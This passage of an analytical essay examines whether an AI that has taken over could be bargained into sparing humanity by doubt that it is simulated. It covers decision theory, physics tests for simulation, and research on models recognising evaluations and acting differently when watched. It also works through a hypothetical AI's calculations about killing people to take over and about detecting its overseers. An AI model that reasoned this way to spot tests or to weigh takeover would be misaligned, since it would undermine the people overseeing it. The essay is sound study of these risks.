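Carlsmith is wary of his own version because those starting credences are hard to judge and large numbers can overwhelm them. Suppose an AI considers one world where it is real and a thousand where it is simulated. Even if it thinks the first is ten times as likely as any one of the others, the odds that it is simulated are 100 to 1. If the AI also compares worlds that contain different numbers of minds, a world with enough simulated minds could outweigh almost any evidence that simulation is impossible. Carlsmith likens this to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger persuades someone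 to hand over money by promising a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems worth the price.

Matolcsi suggests that simulators could give a simulated AI misleading evidence. They could put less competent people in some of their worlds, or make the universe there look much smaller than their own. They might even interfere with an AI's thinking so that it underestimated humanity's chance of building an aligned AI, though he is not sure that this would be ethical. A real AI could then not rely on its own calculation that its makers never had a chance of succeeding. But if it cannot trust its estimate of how often civilisations like its makers' succeed, it also has less reason to think that their descendants are running its world and will reward it.

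### Consciousness and misery as evidence

Simulators might refuse on moral grounds to create certain kinds of AI, and an AI of one of those kinds could then infer that it was not in their simulation. Matolcsi raises this problem for both sentience (the capacity to feel) and misery.

To avoid harming anyone, he would prefer the people in his simulations to be unconscious replicas of people, or characters that willing participants control from outside. He does not apply this preference to the AI, because if simulators never created sentient AIs, a sentient AI in base reality would know that it was not in one of their simulations and would have no reason to please them. He therefore accepts that the simulated AIs may be sentient and that the simulators have duties to them.

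Matolcsi's simulators promise that everyone they create will end up glad to exist, which leaves a gap in his plan. Suppose somebody in base reality builds an AI that suffers because most of the universe is not made of paperclips, and that nothing could make happy. It still wants to make paperclips, so it does not want to be shut down. It could reason that Matolcsi's simulators would never have created it, and that it has nothing to lose by killing everyone. Crueller simulators might have created it, but they would be unlikely to reward it for sparing people. Matolcsi thinks such an AI is unlikely to arise, and he would rather leave the gap than close it by creating miserable AIs. If a simulated AI tried to build a miserable one to see whether anybody would intervene, he would intervene and treat the attempt as a forbidden test.

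Permanent misery could be strong evidence that an AI is real, even if the simulators sometimes broke their promise by accident. Suppose one real AI in a thousand is permanently miserable, but only one simulated AI in a million is. The likelihood ratio is then 1/1,000, and odds of 2 to 1 that an AI is simulated become 1 to 500. But the AI would have to know that its misery was permanent. The simulators promise only that their creations will be glad to exist in the end, so an AI that has been miserable up to now might still be simulated.

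Matolcsi also reasons that he would probably not put conscious people in his simulations. Because he knows he is conscious, he has some evidence that he is not in a simulation of exactly that kind. An AI observing him would lack this evidence because it could not tell whether he was conscious.

One commenter objected that if unconscious replicas of people are possible, Matolcsi cannot know that he is not one. His replica's brain would go through the same physical steps as his and record the same conclusion, that it was conscious. Another commenter agreed, adding that a person's thinking has no access to whether it is conscious, so it would turn out the same either way. A third thought the replica would only act as if it believed it was conscious, because a belief in the full sense is something a mind experiences. On this view, anyone who does believe in this sense that she is conscious can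 know that she is not a replica.

This disagreement about belief makes little difference to an AI that has to decide what to do. Suppose the simulators run only unconscious replicas of sentient AIs. If a sentient AI concludes from its feelings that it is real and ignores the simulators, every replica will reason the same way and ignore them too. An AI that cares only about paperclips would not want this, because ten planets won by an unconscious replica can hold as many paperclips as ten won by a sentient AI. As with the star, even if the AI's feelings are evidence that it is real, it cannot act on that evidence without its replicas acting the same way.

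The commenters' objection works only if such replicas are possible. If consciousness depends only on what a system computes, anything that computes exactly what a sentient AI computes is sentient too, so simulators who refused to create sentient AIs would have to run AIs that computed something different. A sentient AI could then look for the difference in its own program, but only if it knew which programs are sentient. Schwitzgebel argues in *AI and Consciousness* that not even experts know whether AI systems are conscious, and that society will not find out. He thinks that within five to thirty years the most advanced systems might be as richly conscious as ordinary people. An advanced civilisation might know more, but a young AI that has to commit itself early could be unsure whether it was sentient, and the simulators' policy would then give it less evidence that it was real.

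The simulators' scruples also would not necessarily rule out AIs that they did not create. On the alien planets that persuaded Soares, a rogue AI might be conscious or permanently miserable without the simulators having broken any promise. They might feel obliged to prevent its misery, but unless the AI was sure that they would, it could not conclude from its misery that nobody was watching.

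## What an AI could find out by investigating

A young AI may be unable to tell base reality from a simulation from the evidence it already has, but it could gather more by studying its world's physics or building better instruments. It could also make itself more intelligent and reconsider the question. Matolcsi's simulators forbid it to test whether it is simulated until it has bound itself to leave people alone. The more such tests would reveal, the more the AI loses by obeying, and if they would settle the question, it goes without the knowledge it most needs.

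### Deceiving a superintelligence

Before his exchange with Matolcsi, Soares had criticised a plan to make an AI behave well by keeping it unsure whether it was in the real world or still in training. He thought a superintelligence would be able to tell. The real world would be the first environment it had encountered that was large enough to explain where it and its makers came from. It would also be the first with far more computing power than the AI itself, and the first to respond to the AI's cleverest actions in ways its makers could hardly have faked. And because real-world physics is simple, the hypothesis that someone is simulating the world may be more complicated than the hypothesis that it is real.

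The makers could try to hide the difference by altering the AI's mind so that small training worlds seemed large to it. Soares did not call this impossible. But they would have to intercept every check the AI made, and whenever it learned to think in a new way, it might discover the truth by a method they had not blocked. The AI would also be watching for tampering, because the plan works only if it knows that its makers tamper with its beliefs. Soares concluded that anyone who understood a mind well enough to keep deceiving it could build an AI that did not need deceiving.

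Soares was describing an AI cleverer than the people trying to fool it. In Matolcsi's scenario, the simulators are far cleverer than the young AI, and they also control its cameras and memory. They could even alter its thoughts, though Matolcsi expects they could fool it without doing so.

Soares's point about size is much weaker here. An AI that has passed through several small worlds can notice when it reaches a large one, but Matolcsi's AI has known only one world. It can establish that its world contains more computing power than it has itself, but that would also be true in a simulation run by a civilisation with a galaxy's worth of computers. The point about new ways of thinking is stronger, because an AI that keeps improving itself will keep finding new checks to make. That is why Matolcsi asks for the commitment early.

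### Evidence from not being stopped

Matolcsi expects the AI to become more confident that it is real as it spreads through space and nobody stops it, because a larger world takes more resources to simulate and fewer simulators would be willing to run one.

Suppose that 2,000 of 3,000 young AIs are simulated, and that each time the cost of a simulated world rises tenfold, its simulators have a 90% chance of ending it. An AI that knows this and is still running should lower its credence that it is simulated, as shown in the third column of the table.

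| Cost of the AI's world, if simulated | Simulated AIs still running | Credence that it is simulated | The same, if 200 simulators ignore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As at the takeover | 2,000 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 10 times as much | 200 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| 100 times as much | 20 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 times as much | 2 | 0.002 | 0.17 |

The last column allows for what the AI doesn't know about the world outside. If it is simulated, the physics it has learned is the physics of the simulation. The simulators' own universe might permit vastly more computation, so simulating a world that looks enormous from inside could take almost none of their computing power. Matolcsi thinks the AI should doubt both its own perceptions and its estimates of the outer world's size and computing capacity. In the last column, 200 of the 2,000 simulators have so much computing power that they never stop a simulation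 because of the computation it needs. The AI's credence that it is simulated then stays above 1/6, however far the AI spreads.

A larger world may also need less computing power to simulate than it appears to. Simulators could leave a distant galaxy as a few points of light until the AI's probes arrived, and then invent whatever the probes reported. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) expects simulators to save effort in this way. He also expects them to step in before a simulated civilisation uses too much computing power, or to end its simulation soon after it does. He concludes that most civilisations are probably simulated ones that never run simulations of their own, unless base reality allows unlimited computation.

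An AI that has only reached many stars has weaker evidence that it is real than one that has built vast computers and checked their results. Simulators can fake starlight with little computation, but they usually have to do hard calculations in full to supply the correct answers.

Matolcsi's simulators would provide more direct evidence. They plan to reveal themselves when they hand over the reward, so if an AI keeps its side of the bargain and no simulator appears, it can soon conclude that it isn't in one of his simulations. Likewise, if an AI starts harming people and nobody intervenes, it learns that no simulator of Matolcsi's kind is watching. In both cases, the AI gets the evidence only after it has chosen whether to keep the bargain.

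### Looking for a grid

Humans have proposed tests of whether our universe is simulated, and an AI could read the results without breaking any rule against testing. Physicists who simulate the force that holds atomic nuclei together replace continuous space and time with a grid of points. In *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012) asked what we would notice if somebody were simulating our universe on the same kind of cubic grid.

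A grid makes some directions different from others, as moving along a row of a chessboard differs from moving along a diagonal. In a universe simulated on a grid, a particle's energy would depend slightly on its direction relative to the grid. The effect would be far too small to see in slow particles, so the best place to look is in cosmic rays, the most energetic particles that reach Earth. A grid also sets a maximum energy for any particle, and a finer grid sets a higher maximum.

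Cosmic rays become very rare above roughly 10²⁰ electronvolts. In standard physics, this is because protons above that energy slow down when they hit the faint radiation left over from the big bang. If the grid caused the drop instead, the most energetic rays would arrive in a pattern with the symmetry of a cube. If the grid were much finer, the collisions would stop the rays first and hide this pattern. A much coarser grid would not allow rays as energetic as those astronomers have already detected. Beane and colleagues therefore concluded that the grid points can be no more than about 10⁻²⁷ meters apart, around a trillionth of the width of a proton. They obtained weaker limits from the magnetism of the muon, a heavy relative of the electron, and from two ways of measuring the strength of electromagnetism.

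*The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, lists an energy limit that varies across the sky among the things astronomers could look for. Finding one would not prove that anyone is simulating us. Beane and colleagues point out that a field that fills all of space and has a preferred direction could also make directions differ. Space might also be a grid in a universe that nobody is simulating.

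Finding nothing would prove even less. Suppose one simulation in a hundred uses a grid coarse enough to show up in cosmic rays. An AI that puts the odds at 2 to 1 that it is simulated looks for the pattern and does not find it. The likelihood ratio is 0.99, so those odds fall to 1.98 to 1, and its credence falls from 0.667 to 0.664.

The test assumes that the simulators calculate the whole universe, or at least the paths of its cosmic rays, on a regular grid. Beane and colleagues also assumed an early simulation without the corrections that physicists already use to reduce a grid's effects, and they thought only the very first simulations of a universe would be so crude. Better methods would hide most of the signs they considered, but not the maximum energy. Beane and colleagues still held that simulators with finite resources must leave some space between the grid's points, so simulated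 beings could in principle detect the simulation. Bostrom thinks superintelligent simulators would not use such a grid, because filling the observable universe with one would waste an enormous amount of computation.

### Adding up the energy

In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, Vazza (2025) tries to show that simulating our world would take too much energy.

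1. Physics limits how much information a region can hold. For a planet, the limit depends on its mass and radius.
2. Erasing a bit takes energy of at least kT ln 2, where T is the temperature of the computer and k is a constant of nature.
3. Multiplying the number of bits by this minimum gives the energy needed to set up the simulation. Vazza generously assumes a computer as cold as empty space, 2.7 degrees above absolute zero.

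| What the computer simulates | Smallest detail (meters) | Information (bits) | Energy to set it up (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The visible universe | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | 9 × 10¹⁰¹ |
| Earth, in full detail | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ | 3 × 10⁵² |
| Earth, in less detail | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ | 1.7 × 10⁵¹ | 4 × 10²⁸ |

Simulating the visible universe would take over 10³⁰ times as much energy as the universe contains. Simulating Earth in full detail would mean converting the mass of more than 100,000 suns into energy, and every step of the calculation would need a similar amount again. Vazza also considers a less detailed simulation of Earth, which would need only as much energy as the Sun gives off in about two minutes, and accepts that an advanced civilisation could supply that.

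Vazza rejects this last case because it would run too slowly. He set the level of detail by the most energetic neutrinos that detectors have recorded. Neutrinos are particles that pass through the whole planet almost without touching it, so he reasons that the simulation must be fine enough to carry them everywhere, even deep underground. Light crosses the smallest detail in about 4 × 10⁻³² seconds, so following a neutrino at that scale would take more than 10³¹ steps for each second simulated. He calculates that even a computer made from a black hole, the fastest that physics seems to allow, would need geological ages to simulate one second of Earth's history.

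The AI could not detect this slowness from inside, because its clocks and its thoughts would slow down together, even if each of its seconds took a million years outside. But the simulators would have to wait, and Matolcsi's simulators want to see what the AI does over months or years.

Vazza's figures seem to contradict Bostrom's 2003 estimate that a planet-sized computer could simulate the whole mental history of humankind in a second, because the two disagree about what the simulation has to contain. Vazza's computer calculates what every part of the planet is doing, down to a fixed scale. Bostrom's calculates what people think and perceive, and fills in the rest when somebody looks. For example, it would make a neutrino detector flash about as often as physicists expect, without simulating neutrinos passing through the Earth.

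In this calculation, Vazza also assumes that the simulators' physics is like ours. To see what other physics would allow, he randomly varied six constants of nature, each across 20 orders of magnitude. Some of the resulting universes could run the less detailed Earth simulation with reasonable resources, but their constants differed from ours by orders of magnitude. He accepts that if the simulators' laws were entirely different, nobody inside the simulation could work out what was possible in the simulators' world. He compares this to conscious characters in the video game *Pac-Man* trying to deduce gravity or a third dimension.

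In Matolcsi's main plan, the simulators live under familiar physics, because they are descendants of people like the ones the AI has overthrown. They could not simulate every part of a planet as finely as Vazza requires, so the plan would fail if they had to. His reserve plan would still be possible, because it uses a real planet, where no computer has to calculate what the neutrinos do.

### Simulators who cheat

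Bostrom replies to Vazza that simulators don't need to simulate everything. The simulated observers' minds are part of the program, so the simulators can see where someone is about to look and prepare the scene in time. If an observer notices an error, the simulators can edit that observer's memory or rerun the scene from a saved point. With the same computing power, they could also run many more worlds if the worlds were simplified than if they were complete, so he thinks anyone who is simulated is probably in a simplified world.

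Nearly every test in this section would be weaker if simulators could edit the AI's memories. Suppose an AI has examined its world for years and remembers no anomalies. If simulators would have removed any memory of an anomaly, the AI would be almost as likely to remember none in a simulation as in base reality. Remembering none is then very weak evidence that its world is real, however thoroughly it searched.

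Edge and Brown (2026) make a similar case in *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, a commentary on Vazza's article published in the same journal. They argue that simulators need only give each observer a convincing experience that agrees with everyone else's. For example, an electron that drops to a lower energy level has to give off light when someone is measuring it, but the simulation doesn't need to include the electron at other times. They add that experience may take little computation to produce, citing an estimate that a human takes in only about ten bits per second.

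Vazza had anticipated part of this. He accepts that the limits he derived do not obviously rule out a simulation of a single person's brain, in which everything else is a hallucination. But he thinks a simulated world shared by many people would need a detailed model of the Earth soon after they started doing experiments and comparing results. Edge and Brown object that he asserts this without showing it.

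How much detail the simulators can leave out probably depends on who is looking. For a person glancing at a wall, they need to simulate only how it looks. Bostrom's 2003 paper said they couldn't omit the microscopic processes inside devices that rely on them to produce results people can check, and an AI is surrounded by such devices. It also isn't limited to a human's ten bits per second. An AI that has taken over a planet could read millions of instruments at once, keep every reading, and compare them years later. Leaving out detail would therefore save less computation with such an AI than with a human, although simulators who needed to fool it for only a few months would have fewer records to keep consistent.

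Some physicists have argued that the limits on computation rule out simulation. Bostrom discusses a 2017 result by Ringel and Kovrizhin about certain quantum systems that ordinary computers cannot simulate efficiently. Some reporters took it as proof that we are not in a simulation. Bostrom replies that simulators could use quantum computers, or could produce measurements that looked right without calculating the physics behind them.

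*Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) argues that our universe cannot be a simulation, even one run with unlimited computing power. The argument is that a complete theory of physics must include truths that no algorithm can establish, so a computer could reproduce only the part of physics that follows from algorithms.

Even if the theory is right about base reality, the simulators do not have to reproduce all of it. A physicist in a simulation could prove the same theorems, assume that they applied to her own universe, and wrongly conclude that it was real. To avoid her mistake, an AI would need to observe something that no program could have produced. But for any finite record of what an AI has observed, there is a program that can print it.

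### Whether today's models recognise tests

AI developers already face a small version of the simulators' problem. They test their models before release, often in invented situations, and a model that recognises the test may not behave as it would with real users. Whether a model is in a test or in real use is a much narrower question than whether its whole world is a simulation.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), a group that includes researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed each model the records and asked up to five questions about each one, such as whether the exchange probably came from a set of tests or from ordinary use. A record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.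 Because a question that works well for one model may work badly for another, they used part of the collection to choose the best questions for each model.

Li and colleagues report the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real use. A model that guessed at random would get 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones. The study built on a 2025 benchmark by Needham and colleagues, who gave nine models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Li and colleagues say the best result on that benchmark was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks where the model acted as an agent.

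These figures are well above chance, but they would not be enough for a model to be sure of its situation. Suppose a model scores 0.8 on this measure by classifying 80% of tests and 80% of real conversations correctly. When it judges that it is in a test, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4. If only one conversation in a hundred is a test, that judgment should raise its credence that it is in a test from 0.01 to about 0.04.

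Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their results show what the models can work out, but not whether they would consider the question unprompted. Nobody has yet ruled out that a model might hide what it knows.

Li and colleagues summarise research on whether models raise the question themselves. In tests for scheming, Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the report published with the model, describes a rise in such remarks from 20% to 80% during training. Models that do not write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time, but they may still notice them. Researchers have found signals inside several models that indicate whether a text comes from a test, and in some experiments, strengthening or suppressing such signals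 changed a model's behavior.

### Real work mistaken for a test

Models also mistake real use for testing. In one experiment, Li and colleagues took real coding sessions produced by six models and had each of the six judge about 50 sessions from every model. On average, about half of the answers pointed to a test. The rate depended on which model had produced the session: 41% for Claude Opus 4.5, 53% for GPT models, and 60% for Gemini models. The models weren't just favoring their own family, since they scored its sessions almost the same as those from other families. Some of these errors may come from the method, because a question that mentions testing can make a model suspicious.

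This kind of error matters because an AI that suspects it is being tested may not behave better. Li and colleagues note that it might behave well because somebody is watching, or badly because it thinks its actions will have no consequences. Matolcsi's plan depends on the first response. An AI in base reality would be more dangerous if it thought the people around it weren't real and expected no reward for sparing them.

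Developers have tried to make tests harder to recognise by building them from real conversations. In a method that researchers at OpenAI proposed in 2025, the tester removes the last reply from a real conversation and has the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues checked whether this removes traces of the model in the original conversation. They replaced up to nine messages at the end, but the original model's identity still explained between 8% and 11% of the variation in scores, with no steady decline as they replaced more. They measured traces of authorship, not how often a model would recognise one of these rebuilt conversations as a test.

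### From tests to whole worlds

The measurements support Soares's view of present technology. Developers choose everything a model sees during a test, yet the model can often identify it as a test. If people cannot reliably make a test conversation look real, they are very far from being able to simulate a whole world convincingly.

They are much less informative about simulators in the far future, because today's models have an advantage that Matolcsi's AI would lack. Published tests and real conversations are both common in the kind of text models learn from, so a model can learn how the two differ. In the banknote example, such a model would be like a clerk who has handled thousands of genuine and forged notes. Matolcsi's AI has seen only one world, hasn't been told whether that world is real or simulated, and can't be given labeled examples of each kind to learn from.

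The simulators would have a related difficulty in checking their own work. Li and colleagues could measure how recognisable a test was because they had records of real use to compare it with. To make a similar comparison, the simulators would need a sample of AIs that had taken over in base reality. They could get one by watching alien planets, as in the case that persuaded Soares, but otherwise they would have to rely on their theory of how such AIs arise.

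Recognising a test also doesn't help a model work out whether the world it is in is simulated, because developers could test a model in base reality or in a simulation. Even if a model correctly concludes that its conversation is real rather than a test, the person it is talking to may still be simulated.

An AI may claim to be confident that it is real without having one settled credence about its situation. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 records from two tests, one made from software problems and the other from professional work. When they asked about the likely motive behind an exchange, the model said it was to measure performance only 0% to 5% of the time. When they asked where the same exchanges came from, it said they came from a test more than 89% of the time. Both answers make some sense, because the test designers had based their questions on work that people needed done. But a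 model whose answers change this much with the wording may not have a settled credence, and the arguments for and against Soares's claim all assume that the AI has one.

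## How confident the AI must be for its choice to change

An AI that is 80% confident it is in base reality can still have good reason to spare the people around it, because Matolcsi's simulators offer far more than they ask for. The proposal fails only if the AI's confidence is above a certain level, which depends on the size of the reward, what other simulators might want, and how the AI makes decisions. On one theory of rational choice, even an AI that was certain it was real could have reason to keep the bargain.

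### Ten planets against one

The clearest case in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, so that each extra planet is worth as much to it as the last. If it is in base reality and spares the people on Earth, it loses one planet. If it is in one of Matolcsi's simulations and spares them, it gains ten. Let r be its credence that it is in a simulation that will reward it, and suppose for now that the only alternative is base reality. The average gain from sparing people, in planets, is

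10 × r − 1 × (1 − r).

This is positive when r is more than 1/11, or about 0.09. The AI should therefore refuse only if it is more than about 91% confident that it is in base reality.

With two simulated AIs for each real one and no other evidence, r is 2/3 and sparing people gains 6.3 planets on average. The odds of being simulated would have to fall from 2:1 to 1:10 before the AI did better by refusing. That 20-fold drop takes only about 4.3 bits of evidence for base reality. In the earlier example with a billion plausible histories, an AI with a five-bit advantage over the simulators would refuse.

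The simulators can respond by paying more.

| Planets paid for each planet given up | Confidence needed to refuse | Bits of evidence needed, starting from 2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 11 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999999 | 21 |

Doubling the reward offsets one more bit, as does doubling the number of simulations. A civilisation with a whole universe's resources could easily offset 20 bits this way, but not the 80 to 1,000 bits that Soares thought plausible, because it would run out of stars at about 75 bits.

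### When sparing people costs more than a planet

An AI that leaves people on Earth may also have to build its first factories and probes more slowly. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would reduce what it could reach by at most a hundred-millionth, because other civilisations would claim some of that space first. In a universe with 10²² planets, that is 10¹⁴ planets, so an offer of ten planets would be far too small. Matolcsi would offer more. He thinks people who want their families to survive would readily set aside a ten-millionth of humanity's future resources. If two simulated AIs shared those resources, and humanity's universe was as large as the AI's, each would get five times the estimated loss from a year's delay. The AI should then spare people if r is above 1/6.

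No reward the simulators could give would stop the AI from killing people when that helps it take over. If killing millions of people raised its chance of taking over from 90% to 91%, that one percentage point would be worth 10²⁰ planets on average in base reality. The AI would therefore spare them only if it were almost certain that it was in a simulation that would reward it for doing so. Matolcsi accepts that his argument would not stop the AI from killing in such a case.

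The bargain is much easier to strike with an AI that only wants to survive. Matolcsi would give such an AI at most a 25% chance of survival if it harmed people in one of his simulations, and a 50% chance if it left them alone. It would survive for certain if it built an AI aligned with humanity and handed over power. Leaving people alone would therefore raise its chance of survival in a simulation by 25 percentage points. If doing so lowered its chance in base reality by 0.1 points, the AI should leave them alone when r is above 0.004. To refuse, it would have to be 99.6% confident that it was real.

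### Simulated but not rewarded

An AI can be fairly sure that it is simulated and still doubt that anyone will reward it. Before the exchange, Soares had written that some of his own copies across the multiverse are probably in simulations, but that this gave an AI no particular reason to expect extra resources for being kind. Matolcsi replied that the beings most interested in a planet about to build AGI are probably descendants of a civilisation like the one there, or AIs that such a civilisation built. He thought the human descendants had at least as much reason to run simulations as the AIs. He conceded that there might be too many kinds of simulators for the AI to guess what they wanted, but thought this unlikely.

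Simulators who do not care what the AI does make little difference to its choice, because an AI that wants real paperclips loses nothing by giving up a simulated planet. Suppose its credence is 0.25 that it is in base reality, 0.05 that it is in a rewarding simulation, and 0.70 that its simulators are indifferent. Its r is below 1/11, but sparing people gains 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 planets on average and loses only 0.25. The threshold of 1/11 applies only when base reality is the sole alternative to a rewarding simulation. In general, this AI should spare people if it thinks base reality is less than ten times as likely as a rewarding simulation. Simulators who rewarded AIs for killing people would weaken its reason to spare them, and if they were as common and as generous as Matolcsi's, the two offers would cancel out.

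The AI might also doubt that Matolcsi's simulators will ever exist. Wei Dai argued that people today cannot bind their descendants, and compared Matolcsi's promise to a child's vow to spend all his money as an adult on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi answered that an adult would probably keep the vow if it covered only a hundred-millionth of his money. Dai was not persuaded, because he thought people in the far future might value every extra planet as much as the last, so giving up even a tiny share of their resources would be a larger sacrifice for them than for us.

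Another commenter thought an AI would estimate about a 50% chance that humanity keeps the promise. If only half of the simulators keep it, there is one rewarded AI for each real one. Those odds are still ten times what is needed to change the AI's choice.

### Rival simulations

"Two can play this game," Lucius Bushnaq wrote in the comments under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. An AI that had wiped out humanity could run simulations of its own, full of young AIs that nobody would reward for sparing people. A young AI that expected its victorious self to do this would think it less likely that it was in one of humanity's simulations. Bushnaq pointed out that these simulations could be short and crude, since they only have to fool a young AI. If humanity has a small chance p of winning and would run s simulations, the AI needs roughly

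s × p / p′

simulations to bring its younger self's credence in being in one of humanity's down to p′.

In the earlier case, there are 198 AIs in friendly simulations for every 99 in base reality. If each of the 99 victorious AIs runs 30 simulations, that adds 2,970 more young AIs, and a young AI's credence that it is in a friendly simulation drops from 2/3 to about 0.06.

Matolcsi replied that running the simulations would take relatively few resources, but that to change what a young AI does, the victorious AIs would also have to outbid humanity for its cooperation. The 2,970 AIs in rival simulations that offer no planets have nothing at stake, so they can be left out of the comparison, like AIs with indifferent simulators. The friendly simulations still offer 1,980 planets in total, compared with 99 lost in base reality. To cancel that offer, the victorious AIs would have to give 1,881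 planets to simulated AIs that refused it, so each would give up 19 planets to keep one. Matolcsi expects some humans to give up far more than one planet to save Earth, whereas an AI that values all planets equally would not make such a deal.

A further difficulty is that a paperclip maximiser cannot bribe its younger self with planets. It would have turned those planets into paperclips anyway, so the bribe adds no paperclips, and the younger self knows this. An AI that cares about its own survival could do better by promising to keep every simulated copy of itself running forever. Matolcsi says he does not know how to reason about this case. He thinks the AI would still leave people alive, because doing so takes so few resources and would improve its chances if humans are running the simulation.

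Bushnaq doubted that either side would need to run simulations. He imagined Alice and Bob disputing a pie, where Alice would almost certainly win a fight over it. They might settle instead, with Alice taking nearly all of the pie and Bob keeping a slice roughly in proportion to his small chance of winning. Bob would not get a larger slice by promising to simulate Alice many times if he won. Humanity's share likewise depends on how likely it was to win, and Bushnaq did not know whether that share would keep people alive for a billion years or only one year.

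### Choosing an act or choosing a policy

Soares also thought that the number of simulations does no work. His reasons depend on a dispute about what makes a choice rational.

Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act that it expects to cause the best results, given its credences about its situation. Under updateless decision theory, it should choose a policy, which is a rule for what to do on each kind of evidence it might receive. The best policy is the one that would have looked best before the agent had any of that evidence, counting the results everywhere that someone follows or predicts the policy.

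The two theories lead to different choices in a case known as Parfit's hitchhiker. A man is dying in the desert, and a driver who is good at predicting people will take him to town only if she expects him to pay her when they arrive. Once he is at the cash machine, paying can no longer cause his rescue, so a man who follows causal decision theory would keep his money. The driver foresees this and leaves him in the desert. She would rescue a man who follows updateless decision theory, because she foresees that he would pay. Soares says that he would pay because, when he imagines not paying, he imagines dying in the desert.

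The table applies both theories to an AI that wants paperclips. There are two branches of equal weight, one in which the AI takes over and one in which humanity succeeds and makes an offer. Each figure is the number of planets the AI gains by sparing people.

| What humanity does where it succeeds | Causal: average gain for one AI | Updateless: total gain from the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Runs two simulations and pays 10 planets in each | +6.3 | +19 |
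| Runs one simulation and pays 20 planets | +9.5 | +19 |
| Runs 200 simulations and pays nothing | −0.005 | −1 |
| Runs no simulation, but predicts the AI and devotes 20 planets to its goals if it would spare people | −1 | +19 |

In the first row, a causal AI has a credence of 2/3 that it will win ten planets and 1/3 that it will lose one. An updateless AI instead considers its whole policy, which wins 20 planets in the simulations and loses one in base reality, so it does not need to work out which AI it is.

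The first three rows support Soares. An AI can be more than 99% confident that it is simulated and still refuse to spare people if nobody rewards it for doing so. When humanity runs simulations, both theories recommend sparing people whenever the total reward is larger than the total loss from sparing them, however many simulations the reward is divided among. Matolcsi agreed that, for an AI that maximises its expected number of paperclips, a million simulations with a reward of ten planets each are no better than one with a reward of ten million.

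The decision theories disagree about the last row, where nobody simulates the AI and it may know for certain that it is real. A causal AI has nothing to gain by sparing people, but an updateless AI spares them because humanity will make its paperclips in the other branch only if its policy is to spare people. In this case, the bargain would still hold even if every candidate were as confident as Soares claims.

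Evidence can still matter to an updateless AI. Suppose real AIs can see some detail of their world that no simulated AI sees. An AI could adopt the policy of sparing people unless it sees the detail. If the simulators reward only what simulated AIs actually do, an AI with this policy gains 20 planets and loses none, and the people in base reality die. To prevent this, the simulators would have to work out what each AI would do if it saw the detail, and reward only those that would still spare people.

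People also disagree about whether agents should be updateless at all. Anthony DiGiovanni, another commenter, said he cares only about the real world and saw no reason for the man at the cash machine to act as if he cared about worlds that do not exist. Dai no longer fully endorses the updateless theory, though he still prefers it to the other specific theories he knows.

### When an offer is a threat

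Soares had a different objection for AIs that care about their own experiences instead of the planets they control. He argued that such an AI would treat Matolcsi's offer as a threat and ignore it. He counted an offer as a threat if the AI would be better off without it, and if the simulators would have had no reason to make it to an AI that was going to refuse. The Philosophy Defense Force's message to Dr. Evil fits this definition, because the Force made the duplicate only to get him to surrender.

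Suppose an AI wants to maximize the average quality of experience across all its copies. Ruling a universe scores 100, and owning ten planets in somebody else's universe scores 10. With no simulations, its average is 100. With two simulations in which it earns the reward, the average falls to (100 + 10 + 10) / 3 = 40. The AI would prefer not to be simulated, and if the simulators can foresee that it will refuse their offer, they have no reason to simulate it. An AI that cares about the total gains from the offer, because its total rises from 100 to 120, so the offer is not a threat to it.

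Matolcsi replied that he was bargaining with AIs that want things like paperclips, and that he never threatens to destroy such things. A paperclip maximiser ends up with more paperclips because the simulators exist, so Soares's objection does not apply to it. He also gives other AIs some chance of survival even if they don't cooperate, partly so that they benefit from having been created and the offer does not count as a threat, but that would not satisfy the AI that wants a high average.

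Refusing to give in to threats protects an AI only if the people making them foresee the refusal and change their plans because of it. In a discussion of Rolf Nelson's earlier proposal, someone suggested that a rogue AI could rewrite itself before looking at the outside world so that it could not understand such threats. Another participant replied that people might carry out the threat anyway, in which case the rewrite would only harm the AI.

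### Whether the AI has to doubt that it is real

Matolcsi thought his critics were far too sure that the first AI to take over would reason in an updateless way. He saw a decent chance that it would be closer to a causal reasoner, as he believes many humans are, and it might not even weigh probabilities against payoffs consistently. He therefore wanted to divide the reward among many simulations, so that an AI that only estimated how likely it was to be simulated would arrive at a high probability. This would take few extra resources, because he expects running the simulations to require little compared with the rewards.

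One commenter doubted that humans are causal reasoners, given how they respond to threats. Soares objected that if the plan works only on an AI that reasons badly in one particular way, someone has to explain how the AI will end up reasoning that way. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, added that others could exploit the same weakness, so humanity would have to compete with them for whatever the AI gave up. Matolcsi hoped that the AI would think first of simulators like his.

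These objections count against relying on an AI's mistakes, but less against running simulations, because both kinds of AI in the table accept the first two offers and only the updateless one accepts an offer based on prediction alone. Matolcsi also estimated about a 50% chance that predicting an AI accurately would itself require some kind of simulation.

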